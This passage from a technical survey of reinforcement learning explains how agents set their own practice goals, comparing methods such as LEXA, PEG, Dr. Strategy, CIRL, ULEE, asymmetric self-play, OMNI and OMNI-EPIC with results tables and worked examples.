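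LEXA still needed its explorer. When Mendonca and colleagues removed it in the bins environment, the agent didn't discover the more interesting tasks. While exploring, LEXA also happened to achieve test goals involving several objects much more often than SkewFit, which practises goals resembling rare images it has already seen.

### Standard rewards as goal images

Researchers usually define a task with a reward function and not a picture. To compare LEXA with agents trained in the usual way, Mendonca and colleagues made goal images for seven of the tasks that Sekar and colleagues had used. For the reward that pays a walker for standing upright, for example, they showed LEXA a picture of the walker standing. They then scored its behaviour with the original reward function, which LEXA had never seen:

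| Task | LEXA, given an image | Plan2Explore, given the reward function afterwards | DrQ-v2, trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 957 | 331 | 968 |
| Hopper, stand | 840 | 841 | 957 |
| Cart and pole, balance | 886 | 950 | 989 |
| Cart and pole, balance (rare rewards) | 996 | 860 | 983 |
| Pendulum, swing up | 788 | 792 | 837 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 969 | 962 | 909 |
| Two-jointed arm, reach a small target | 937 | 66 | 970 |

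These scores are impressive for an agent that never received a reward. But Mendonca and colleagues ran LEXA only once on each task and stopped training early, and they warn against using the results for rigorous comparisons.

The choice of tasks matters more. In all seven, the agent has to get into a certain state and stay there, which an image can show. Seven of the 20 tasks in the Plan2Explore tests involve running, walking, hopping or spinning, and the comparison with LEXA includes none of them. When the cheetah runs, its reward is

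r = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

where *v* is its forward speed in metres per second. At 5 m/s it earns 0.5 per step. A picture of the cheetah in mid-stride doesn't show *v*, and an achiever could match it by holding the pose without moving. An image also can't show that a robot should use little energy, carry a glass without spilling it, or open either of two cupboards.

LEXA can't serve such rewards because a person can't specify a task like running with a still image, not because it explores too little. Plan2Explore, whose explorer works in almost the same way, scored 784 at running once it had the reward function, compared with 889 for the agent trained on that reward. Its experience therefore contained enough information about running.

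In principle, any reward can be turned into a goal. In the 2026 blog post *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues prove this by adding two final states to the environment, success and failure. They scale the reward *r* to lie between 0 and 1 and change what follows each action:

- With probability γ, the environment carries on as before.
- With probability (1 − γ)r, the agent moves to the success state and stays there.
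- With probability (1 − γ)(1 − r), it moves to the failure state and stays there.

The probability of ending in success is then the average reward, with later steps weighted less. A cheetah running at a steady 5 m/s has a 50% chance of success, and one running at 8 m/s has an 80% chance. The policy most likely to reach the success state is therefore the best policy for the original reward.

This doesn't make images more expressive, though, because no camera can photograph the success state. The chance of reaching that state also depends on the reward function, so an agent that explores before anyone has chosen a reward can't practise reaching it.

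### PEG and the choice of practice goals

LEXA's achiever picks its practice goals at random from memory. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, kept the rest of LEXA but replaced this step. Their method, PEG, follows Go-Explore in spending the first half of each episode travelling to a goal and the second half exploring from there. It picks the goal *g* that maximises

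E[V(s_T)]

where s_T is the state in which the achiever actually ends up when it aims for *g*, and V is the exploration reward the explorer can expect from that state onwards. To estimate this, PEG samples candidate goals, runs the achiever towards each of them inside the world model, and scores the places where it stops.

An unreachable goal can still be useful. Aiming for a point inside a wall might leave the agent at the entrance to an unexplored corridor, while reaching a rarely visited dead end might leave it with little to explore. In that case, PEG would choose the point inside the wall, and it did sometimes choose impossible goals in a maze for a four-legged robot. Halfway through training with PEG, the robot had made about 68,000 visits to states in the far corner of the maze, compared with about 3,000 with the next best method, which picks rarely seen states as goals.

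Hu and colleagues tested PEG and the other methods on goals that they had chosen to require a lot of exploration. The hardest was a stack of three blocks, which a robot arm using PEG built in about 30% of attempts. The other methods succeeded in close to 0%, although they also learned to pick up blocks and stack two. In the maze, PEG never reached a test goal without its exploration phase. But the goals were lists of positions and angles rather than images, which avoids much of the difficulty that LEXA had with distances.

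In these experiments, LEXA did worse than an agent that collected data only with the explorer, so sending the achiever to random goals didn't help exploration. Hu and colleagues also doubt that purely unsupervised exploration can succeed in a reasonable time when an environment allows an extremely large number of goals, and they expect an agent to need some information about the later tasks. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes an agent that gets such information. It also uses a world model, temporal distance and episodes in the style of Go-Explore, but it takes its practice goals from demonstrations, so it sets fewer of its own than LEXA.

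### Dr. Strategy and long distances

A single achiever has a great deal to learn if it must reach every image from every starting point. *Dr. Strategy* (Hamed, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits the task between two policies. Its agent groups the model states it has seen into a limited number of clusters and treats the centre of each as a landmark. A "highway" policy learns to travel to landmarks, and the achiever practises only on goals a short distance away. Given a goal image, the agent uses the highway policy to reach the landmark nearest the goal, then switches to the achiever for the remaining distance. During training, it also explores from landmarks, favouring those with the most left to discover nearby.

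Hamed and colleagues compared it with their own reimplementation of LEXA. These are the success rates in percent:

| Environment | LEXA | Dr. Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rooms | 19.8 | 94.0 |
| Nine rooms in a spiral | 21.2 | 96.5 |
| 25 rooms | 9.6 | 67.1 |
| Small 3D maze | 51.1 | 86.7 |
| Large 3D maze | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Kitchen | 24.3 | 19.4 |

Landmarks help most when the agent has a long way to go. In the large maze, big areas have the same colour, which makes landmarks hard to tell apart. Images of the kitchen also look much alike because the camera never moves, and the tasks there take few actions. LEXA's 24.3% in the kitchen is well below the 37.5% that Mendonca and colleagues reported, so the reimplementation may have been weaker than the original.

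When Hamed and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that using landmarks to reach goals contributed more than using them to explore, especially in the nine-room environment. Most of that benefit disappeared if the achiever practised on distant goals as well as nearby ones. As with the failures of DIAYN and GCSL in the kitchen, the main obstacle was learning to reach places rather than discovering them. Their results also differ from those of Hu and colleagues in that LEXA beat the version that collected data only with its explorer in all six environments. Whether random practice goals help may therefore depend on the environment or on the use of images.

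### Goals from a single demonstration

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach questioned whether an agent needs a separate explorer. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need* (2025), they gave an agent one observation of the desired result and no rewards. It learned to move its gripper, then to push a block, then to pick the block up and place it, all before it had ever put the block in the right place. But people chose the goal before training, so the result is only weak evidence about preparing for goals that nobody has specified yet.

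*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes CIRL, an agent that sets its own goals. CIRL practises reaching the states it has visited least. A person later specifies a goal by demonstrating the behaviour once, and CIRL has to infer what the demonstrator was trying to reach, then go there. Each practice attempt is labelled with the goal CIRL set for it, so the attempts can be used to train a network that infers goals from behaviour.

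Inferring a demonstrator's goal is hard because the demonstrator may spend most of the time somewhere else. Suppose someone is trying to get into the next room, but the door opens on only half of their pushes. If the discount factor γ is 0.5, they spend two-thirds of their discounted time in the first room. An agent that infers preferences from time spent would conclude that they want to be in the first room, and would imitate them by staying there. Wantlin and colleagues prove that a well-known method designed for arbitrary reward functions can make this mistake. In their example, this happens only if γ is below 2/3, which is unusually low, but if the door opened on 1% of pushes, it would happen at any γ below about 0.99. CIRL avoids the mistake by accounting for how hard each goal is to reach.

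They also compared practising on self-chosen goals with practising on the same kind of goals as in the test. In mazes, the advantage of self-chosen goals grew with the size of the maze, and practising on the test goals eventually failed. With a simulated ant and an arm that pushes objects, practising on the test goals worked better.

CIRL partly solves the problem of speed. Wantlin and colleagues trained ants to run forward, jump and flip using ordinary reward functions, then had CIRL imitate them. CIRL came closer to the ants' scores than two earlier methods did, because its goals included the velocity and rotation of the ant's body as well as its position. Running at 5 m/s can be a goal, but only if someone includes speed in the goal encoding. Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the goal space is large enough to capture the task, and that not every reward amounts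 to reaching a goal. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BeJEPA*, similarly define a humanoid robot's goals by its position, heading and posture.

Another way around a limited goal space is to recover a world model from an agent that has only learned to reach goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) does this for a simulated two-jointed arm trained to reach just four fingertip positions. The researchers extracted a model of the arm's movements from the agent's estimates of future reward, then trained new policies inside that model. These policies were close to optimal on all three test tasks. Agents that were better at reaching their training goals also tended to contain more accurate models. The arm is a very simple system, but the result suggests that practising goals can teach an agent things about its environment that are useful for tasks those goals can't specify.

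## ULEE, which practises on self-set goals in order to adapt to unknown ones

LEXA needs a picture of the result a person wants, and CIRL needs a demonstration. An agent that gets neither has to work out its goal from the rewards it receives. ULEE (Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration), which Pappalardo presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, trains an agent for this situation.

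ULEE generates its own goals during training, but the policy that practises them never receives a description of the goal. Its only inputs are what it can see, its previous action, its previous reward and a signal that a new episode has begun. It works on the same goal for at least 20 episodes in a row, which Pappalardo calls a lifetime, and keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Training maximises the reward over the whole lifetime, so spending an episode searching is worthwhile if it leads to more reward later. A goal-conditioned agent never has to practise this kind of search because it is given its goal, such as reaching cell (8,3).

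The method combines two older ideas. In asymmetric self-play, one agent sets goals for another. In unsupervised meta-learning, an agent practises learning new tasks without anyone writing the practice tasks.

### Asymmetric self-play

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two agents called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and then stops. If the environment can return to its starting state, Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. If actions are reversible, Bob can instead start from there and undo what Alice did. Their rewards are

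R_B = −c · t_B

R_A = c · max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps each agent takes and *c* is a scaling constant. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob takes 25, Alice earns 15c. Once Bob can do the task in 10 steps, Alice earns nothing for it and has to find another.

If Bob fails, t_B is all the time left in the episode after Alice's turn. In an 80-step episode, a task that Bob fails earns Alice 70c − 10c = 60c if it took her 10 steps, but only 50c − 30c = 20c if it took her 30. Alice therefore does best by setting the simplest tasks that Bob can't yet do.

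Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small, predictable world, this game can become stable only once Bob knows the fastest route between any two states. The argument doesn't extend to neural networks trained in small steps. When the agents controlled a simulated worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction, because the reward encourages Alice to find one hard task rather than a variety.

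Self-play helped Bob learn external tasks, which the researchers mixed in with the self-play episodes. In the strategy game StarCraft, Bob learned to produce soldiers much faster with self-play, and his final scores were higher than those of an agent given a bonus for reaching rarely seen states. However, the researchers counted only the episodes spent on the external task, not those spent on self-play. The benefit also depended on how similar the self-play tasks were to the external task. In one maze, where the external task required turning on a light, self-play helped much less when it had mostly taught Bob to leave the light off.

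Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) later dropped the external tasks from training. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, they trained Bob to control a simulated robot arm using only goals set by Alice, then tested Bob zero-shot on hand-designed tasks. Bob learned to push, flip, pick up and stack blocks. Agents trained directly on the test tasks never learned to pick up or stack blocks, even with a hand-designed curriculum. After larger-scale training with up to ten objects of varied shapes, Bob could also set a table and solve simple puzzles, but had trouble with rolling balls and with stacks of more than three blocks.

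This success depended on imitation. Each of Alice's goals comes with a solution, the actions Alice took to reach it, and whenever Bob failed, the researchers also trained it to copy those actions. Without this training, Bob solved none of the test tasks. The method also needs a simulator that can put Bob back exactly where Alice started. Bob always receives the target state as an input, so it never has to find out what the goal is.

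### Unsupervised meta-learning

Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Usually a person has to write the training tasks. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) instead generated them with DIAYN, the skill-discovery method. They discarded the skills and kept the discriminator, which gave them one reward function per skill number. They used these as practice tasks for MAML, an algorithm that searches for starting weights that can be fine-tuned to a new task in a few updates.

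They tested the method on three simulated bodies: a point moving in a plane, a two-legged cheetah that had to run at given speeds, and a four-legged ant that had to reach given positions. On all three, it learned faster than both an agent starting from scratch and one pre-trained to seek novelty. It eventually matched meta-learning on hand-designed tasks for the point and the cheetah, but not for the ant. Even a discriminator with random weights produced useful practice tasks for the point and the ant. This suggests that much of the benefit came from practising with the same body and surroundings, whatever the tasks were.

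Gupta and colleagues also asked which practice goals are best when nothing is known about the later goals. They considered a learner that tries places at random until it finds the reward, then always returns there. If it tries a particular place with probability ρ on each attempt, it needs 1/ρ attempts on average to find a reward there.

Suppose the reward is in room A with probability 0.8 and in room B with probability 0.2. The best policy tries the rooms in proportion to the square roots of these probabilities, so it tries A 2/3 of the time and B 1/3 of the time. It needs an average of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 attempts. But if the probabilities are wrong and the reward is always in B, it needs 3 on average. Trying both rooms equally often takes 2 attempts on average wherever the reward is, and no other policy has a lower worst-case average. Gupta and colleagues conclude that practice goals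 should be spread evenly.

Their analysis assumes a world without randomness and a learner with no memory of its failures. A learner that remembered finding nothing in A would go straight to B, so it would never need more than two attempts. ULEE trains a policy that can learn to search this way.

Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, took two steps in the same direction. Their agent adapts through its memory rather than through changes to its weights, and its practice tasks change as it learns. The algorithm regularly sorts the agent's past behaviour into clusters and turns each cluster into a task, but it doesn't measure whether a task is too easy or too hard for the agent.

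### Difficulty after adaptation

ULEE does measure this. It defines the difficulty of a goal as

d(g) = 1 − (average success rate over the last *K* episodes of a lifetime)

with *K* set to 5. Earlier methods mostly judged a goal by how well the agent did on it immediately. ULEE ignores the early episodes, because the policy is supposed to use them for searching. This changes which goals look useful, as three invented goals show:

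| Goal | Success in the first episode | Successes in the last five | Immediate difficulty | Difficulty after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a nearby ball | 60% | 5 of 5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Merge two objects from different rooms | 5% | 3 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Merge four objects in the right order | 0% | 0 of 5 | 1 | 1 |

ULEE practises on goals with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. It measures difficulty after the policy has adapted, so it chooses the goal with two objects. If it used immediate difficulty, it would choose the goal with the ball, which the policy already masters within a lifetime.

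Measuring the difficulty of every possible goal would take a whole lifetime for each, so ULEE trains a network to predict it. The full cycle has five steps:

1. In a new environment, a separate goal-search policy explores for two episodes. Every 15th state it visits becomes a candidate goal, which gives about 35 candidates.
2. The difficulty predictor estimates how hard each candidate is, based on the starting state and the state in which the goal was reached.
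3. ULEE discards candidates outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 and picks one of the others at random. If none are left, it picks from the full list.
4. The main policy practises the chosen goal for one lifetime.
5. The success rate in the last five episodes becomes training data for the predictor. The goal-search policy then trains for three more episodes, in which its reward at each step is the predicted difficulty of the state it has reached.

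To continue the example, three successes out of five give a measured difficulty of 0.4, and the predictor learns from this along with other recent results. Suppose it then rates four candidates in the next environment at 0.03, 0.35, 0.72 and 0.96. ULEE discards the first and last, and picks each of the other two with 50% probability.

Like Alice, the goal-search policy earns more for goals that the main policy fails at. It would earn the most for reaching the candidate rated 0.96, even though ULEE discards that goal as too hard. The search therefore keeps moving towards harder goals, while the upper limit on difficulty keeps practice within the main policy's reach. Every candidate is at least possible, because the goal-search policy has already reached it.

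Choosing suitable goals is especially important for ULEE because it can't use hindsight relabelling. It trains with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, so the policy learns very little from a lifetime without a success.

A goal can be of medium difficulty and still offer nothing to learn. If a door opened at random on half of all attempts, going through it would have a difficulty of about 0.5 however skilled the policy became, and ULEE would keep selecting that goal. Selecting goals by learning progress would avoid this, since the success rate would stop changing. Pappalardo suggests measuring learning progress after adaptation, but leaves this to future work.

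ULEE's main policy sees only a 5 × 5 square of cells, but during pre-training the simulator gives the full state of the environment to the system that generates goals and checks for success. The policy doesn't need the full state at test time, but pre-training a physical robot this way would require something like the tracking system that Forestier and colleagues used.

### Searching for unknown goals

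Pappalardo tested ULEE in XLand-MiniGrid, a large collection of grid worlds, with 13 × 13 cells divided into four or six rooms. A task might be to hold a certain object or place one object next to another. Hidden rules can transform objects, for example by turning two adjacent objects into a third. In the easiest of the three benchmarks, the agent can reach the goal without triggering any rules. In the other two, it may first have to trigger up to two rules, and other rules can lead to dead ends. An agent that succeeds at step *t* of a 256-step episode earns 1 − 0.9*t*/256, and one that fails earns nothing.

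ULEE practised for 5 billion steps without external rewards, plus another 1.25 billion for the goal-search policy. Pappalardo then tested it on tasks from a held-out set of 100,000. After 20 episodes, it had reached more than twice as many goals as either random behaviour or DIAYN in all three benchmarks. It also got better at reaching goals it had already found. By the 30th episode, its average return was up to three times its initial level, without any change to its weights.

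The comparison with DIAYN is informative because DIAYN's discriminator had the same access to the full state as ULEE. But it is limited, since DIAYN had only ten skills and could adapt only by trying each twice and keeping the best, which is a crude method when there are thousands of different goals.

Pappalardo's comparisons between versions of ULEE help explain why it works. Versions with a random goal-search policy improved during the first few episodes and then stagnated. Limiting the difficulty of goals clearly helped these versions. Measuring difficulty after adaptation worked better than measuring it immediately, and the advantage grew on harder benchmarks. However, all versions used settings chosen for the full method, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty also seems to help language models. In *Tool-R0* (2026), where a generator writes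 tool-use tasks for a solver, removing the reward for suitable difficulty lowered average accuracy by 4.3 percentage points.

ULEE still failed at most of the harder tasks. In two of the three benchmarks, it earned no return on 60% of tasks, even in the last 10 of its 30 episodes. One reason may be that its memory reaches back only about 256 steps, the length of one failed episode. After several failures, its memory covers only the latest one, so it may search the same places again. Each episode of a lifetime began from the same state, which made the tests easier because the policy could repeat roughly the same route once it had found a goal.

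### Fine-tuning after ULEE

The tasks themselves were also hard. Pappalardo trained agents directly on the external rewards of 2,048 held-out tasks for up to 1 billion steps. Agents that started from ULEE's weights did better throughout than those that started from DIAYN's weights or from scratch, with or without a curiosity bonus. On the two harder benchmarks, agents without ULEE's weights left at least 40% of tasks unsolved, and no method solved 80%.

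ULEE's weights were also a better starting point for ordinary meta-learning, in which the agent practises on hundreds of thousands of tasks with external rewards. After 5 billion steps of this training, agents that started from ULEE's weights still did better on held-out tasks than agents that started from scratch.

As in URLB, the agents that started from scratch didn't get the pre-training steps, 6.25 billion in this case. XLand-MiniGrid already has a huge supply of tasks with rewards, so testing whether self-set goals are worth practising there would require comparing ULEE with an agent trained on those tasks for all 11.25 billion steps.

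### Object counts and grid layouts

ULEE's results also depended on its goal representation. By default, a goal is a count of each kind of object on the grid, so picking up a ball or merging two objects can achieve a new goal, but walking across a room can't. Pappalardo also tried a version in which a goal is the exact layout of the grid, including the agent's position, so every step the agent takes leads to a different possible goal.

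After pre-training both versions in the harder four-room worlds, Pappalardo tested them on classic MiniGrid tasks with different room layouts. The table gives the average return after 20 episodes of adaptation, with the standard deviation across four training runs:

| Task | Random | DIAYN, layouts | ULEE, counts | ULEE, layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.16 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
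| UnlockPickUp | 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.68 ± 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| DoorKey-8x8 | 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.24 ± 0.24 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Empty-8x8 | 0.11 | 0.72 ± 0.42 | 0.64 ± 0.22 | 0.70 ± 0.25 |
| Empty-16x16 | 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.42 | 0.23 ± 0.15 | 0.53 ± 0.36 |
| EmptyRandom-8x8 | 0.24 | 0.77 ± 0.34 | 0.49 ± 0.30 | 0.61 ± 0.33 |
| EmptyRandom-16x16 | 0.15 | 0.59 ± 0.32 | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.31 |

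The first three tasks involve keys and locked doors. Practising with object counts worked far better on Unlock and UnlockPickUp, probably because it had taught the policy to handle objects. In the empty rooms, where the agent only has to walk to a target, practising with layouts gave the higher average on all four tasks. In the larger room with random starting positions, the policy trained on counts did barely better than random behaviour.

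Each version had only four runs, and the evidence for these two patterns differs greatly in strength. The difference on Unlock is about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but the difference of 0.30 on Empty-16x16 is only about one and a half times its standard error. The differences on the four empty-room tasks are all in the same direction, but all four tasks used the same four pre-trained policies, so the results aren't independent. DIAYN averaged higher than either version of ULEE in the empty rooms, again with large spreads, so there is no sign that ULEE's choice of goals helped with simple navigation.

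Object counts also suited the main benchmarks, because the rules in XLand-MiniGrid replace objects, and each replacement changes the counts. Pappalardo describes both representations as reasonable proxies that don't depend on the task. But as with the speed and head-height goals for Half-Cheetah, the designer's choice of goal space made some of the later tasks easier to prepare for.

Even so, the goal representation restricts ULEE less than it restricts LEXA. Some XLand-MiniGrid tasks require an object to be at a particular position, which object counts can't express. A goal-conditioned policy trained on counts couldn't take such a goal as input. ULEE's policy can still pursue it because it needs only the reward at test time, although the representation affects which goals the policy has practised.

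### Adding external rewards

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, question whether training needs to exclude external rewards entirely. They point out that people who train agents in simulators can usually write rewards for some tasks, though not for everything they might later want. Their agent, MetaBFM, therefore practises on the available rewards while learning to maximise many reward functions that nobody has specified. It matched ordinary meta-learning on the kinds of reward it had trained with, and it could also adapt to reward functions outside the training set.

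ULEE's policy receives no reward for exploring, so it learns to search only because searching helps it reach goals. MetaBFM adds a novelty bonus that fades over the episodes of a single task, and users can choose its weight at test time.

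## OMNI, which lets a language model choose the tasks worth learning

ULEE filters its practice goals by difficulty, but a goal can be suitably difficult and still pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Because each new arrangement can be learned, an agent that follows its learning progress could go on like this indefinitely. A large task space contains countless such variations.

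OMNI, short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", therefore adds a second filter. It gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and asks which other tasks would be interesting to learn next. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models have learned what is interesting from the large amount of text people have written about what interests or bores them. They call a model used this way a model of interestingness.

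### From success rates to practice time

OMNI measures learning progress with two moving averages. At regular intervals, it tests the agent on every task and corrects the success rate *t* for luck, using the success rate of an agent that acts at random:

p = (t − t_random) / (1 − t_random)

If random actions succeed 20% of the time and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, *p* is 0.5. OMNI then updates the two averages:

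p_recent ← 0.1 · p + 0.9 · p_recent

p_gradual ← 0.1 · p_recent + 0.9 · p_gradual

The second average lags behind the first, so the two diverge when the success rate changes and converge again once it settles. Suppose an agent has always failed at a task and then begins to succeed every time. After three tests, the first average is 0.27 and the second is 0.05.

Before comparing the averages, OMNI rescales both with a function that stretches out low success rates:

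f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1)

On this scale, an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 0.19, while one from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.015. Learning progress is then |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|. Zhang and colleagues call it bidirectional because, like Baranes and Oudeyer's measure, it is also high when the agent is getting worse at a task.

OMNI turns each task's progress into a weight between 0 and 1 by subtracting the average progress over all tasks, dividing by the standard deviation, and applying the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to the result *z*.

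Next, OMNI uses the language model to sort the tasks into interesting and boring ones. It puts the task with the highest success rate on a list of interesting tasks, then asks the model which of the remaining tasks would be boring for an agent that can already do the ones on the list. It sets those aside, adds the remaining task with the highest success rate to the list, and asks again until it has sorted every task. It then multiplies the weights of the boring tasks by 0.001 and scales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

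Here are the results for three tasks with invented success rates:

| | Collect wood | Collect 5 wood | Make a stone pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_recent | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| p_gradual | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Learning progress | 0.015 | 0.192 | 0.179 |
| Weight | 0.196 | 0.688 | 0.650 |
| Chance of practice, learning progress only | 13% | 45% | 42% |
| Verdict | Interesting | Boring | Interesting |
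| Chance of practice, OMNI | 23% | 0.1% | 77% |

The agent would spend almost half its time learning to collect five pieces of wood with learning progress alone, but with OMNI it spends most of its time on the pickaxe.

### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting coal or making an iron sword, and added 90 boring ones that repeat them in larger numbers. They also added 1,023 placeholders for tasks that were too hard, which the agent failed by definition.

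The agents trained for 100 million steps, with GPT-3 as the model of interestingness. Zhang and colleagues ran each method ten times and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time:

| | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks learned | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Average success on interesting tasks | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

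Subtracting the second row from the first suggests that OMNI's agent also learned about 68 boring tasks, even though it hardly ever practised them, compared with about 46 for learning progress alone. This is transfer, but only to repeats of what the agent had practised, since an agent that can reliably collect one piece of wood can probably collect several. OMNI also did better in a shorter experiment with hunger and enemies restored.

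In BabyAI, a task was a sequence of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. Most of the 1,364 possible sequences were very hard. OMNI's agent learned eight sequences, compared with four for learning progress and one for uniform sampling. The average success rate over all tasks was below 1% for every method.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with an "oracle", a hand-written list of interesting tasks. OMNI did about as well as the oracle in both environments, and only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference. They take this as a sign that language models can capture much of what people find interesting.

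But the prompts gave the model a lot of help. The Crafter prompt included three worked examples. In the first, the agent can already collect wood, and the example answers mark collecting two or three pieces as not interesting. The boring tasks in the experiment were the same kind of repeat. The BabyAI examples likewise explained that recombinations of mastered tasks are not interesting. The close match with the oracle therefore shows that the model could apply a rule its users had demonstrated, which is weaker evidence that it had its own sense of what is interesting.

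In another experiment, the model's judgement went wrong. Zhang and colleagues added synonyms, so that "collect wood" and "gather wood" were separate tasks with the same test of success. GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, as most people would, but the agent had no prior knowledge of language, so the two commands were unrelated to it. OMNI's agent learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 using learning progress alone and 389 for the oracle. When Zhang and colleagues added to the prompt that the agent didn't understand synonyms, the number rose to 393. What is interesting for a person to learn can therefore differ from what is useful for a particular agent to practise, and in this experiment a person had to notice the difference.

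### A kitchen with no fixed list of tasks

In a third experiment, GPT-4 invented the tasks. The agent was in a simulated kitchen, where it could pick up, open, slice or fill things. GPT-4 received lists of the tasks the agent could and couldn't do, but no worked examples, and proposed three new tasks meant to be learnable and interesting. It also wrote a test for each task, as a series of states the kitchen had to pass through.

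In one example, the agent could find the apple, the knife and the potato but couldn't pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. Its test for the slicing task requires the potato to be in view, then the knife, and then the potato to be sliced, but doesn't check that the agent used the knife.

After a million steps, OMNI's agent had learned 13 tasks, where learning a task this time meant reaching 60% success. An agent that used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks learned two, and one that sampled random tasks uniformly learned none.

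This comparison provides little evidence about interestingness. A random task could require up to ten kitchen states in a row, while one of GPT-4's might only require the agent to look at the coffee machine. GPT-4 had instructions to keep the tasks learnable, and the random generator did not. Because testing an agent on infinitely many tasks is impossible, Zhang and colleagues also scored each agent only on tasks that its own method had already sampled, which favours a method that proposes easy tasks.

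### What OMNI leaves unknown about outside goals

In Crafter and BabyAI, the experimenters wrote every task, and the environment gave the agent an external reward for completing it. OMNI only decided how much time the agent spent on each task. The kitchen agent comes closer to being autotelic, at least if GPT-4 counts as part of it, because GPT-4 chose the goals and wrote the tests for whether the agent had achieved them.

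None of the three experiments gave a trained agent a goal set independently. For the kitchen, such a test might use a hundred chores written by people who hadn't seen GPT-4's tasks, and measure how many the agent could do without further training or after a little more. OMNI was partly meant to prepare agents for such requests. In BabyAI, GPT-4 was asked for skills that would help the agent with new tasks someone might give it. But the kitchen agent learned the meaning of words only from the tasks it practised, so it would probably fail at any chore described in unfamiliar words.

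The experiments show that filtering out near-duplicates lets an agent learn more of a large task set that is full of them, but they leave open whether the skills a language model labels interesting are the ones that help with later requests.

### OMNI-EPIC, which also writes the environments

The kitchen was still a fixed place with a fixed list of objects. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed this limit by having language models program the environments as well. The system keeps an archive of earlier tasks and repeats six steps:

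1. Pick a task from the archive at random and retrieve the ones most similar to it, including failures.
2. Show these to a language model, which describes a new task that should be interesting and learnable.
3. Have a language model write the code for a physics simulator, including the world, the reward, the conditions for ending an episode and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to repair it.
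4. Ask a language model whether the new task is interesting compared with the most similar ones in the archive. If it isn't, discard it.
5. Train an agent on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task already learned.
6. If the agent passes the test of success, archive the task as learned. If not, have the model revise the environment and try again, and after a limited number of attempts, archive the task as a failure.

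In one run, a simulated R2-D2 robot learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and OMNI-EPIC discarded one as uninteresting. Later tasks built on earlier ones. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, OMNI-EPIC generated a bridge with both. The robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and the later platform tasks left out the box.

The number of successes is less reliable when the system writes its own tests. When Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether the robot had succeeded, their answers agreed with the system's test code 72.7% of the time.

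The measure of progress has a similar weakness. It counts tasks that the agent has learned and that a language model rates as interesting. OMNI-EPIC scored higher than a version that wasn't prompted to generate interesting tasks, but this is partly to be expected when a language model does the rating. OMNI-EPIC's task descriptions and code were also more varied than that version's, which is more independent evidence that prompting for interesting tasks increases variety.

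Faldor and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each task, so they had no single agent to test on goals set by others. They acknowledge that they have no evidence of generalization across tasks, and say their university lab lacked the resources to train one agent on all of them. Training a single agent on many tasks is plausible, since DeepMind had already done it in XLand, a large space of generated tasks. But Faldor and colleagues did not test whether choosing tasks because they are interesting makes a better training set.

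### Later tests on outside tasks

Two of the OMNI-EPIC researchers have since measured performance on an outside benchmark. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write practice levels for Craftax. An early level might provide extra resources and ready-made workstations, and a later one might take them away. After 2 billion steps, the agent averaged 48.55 in 1,024 unseen worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training in the game. It defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while agents trained by the other methods never defeated one.

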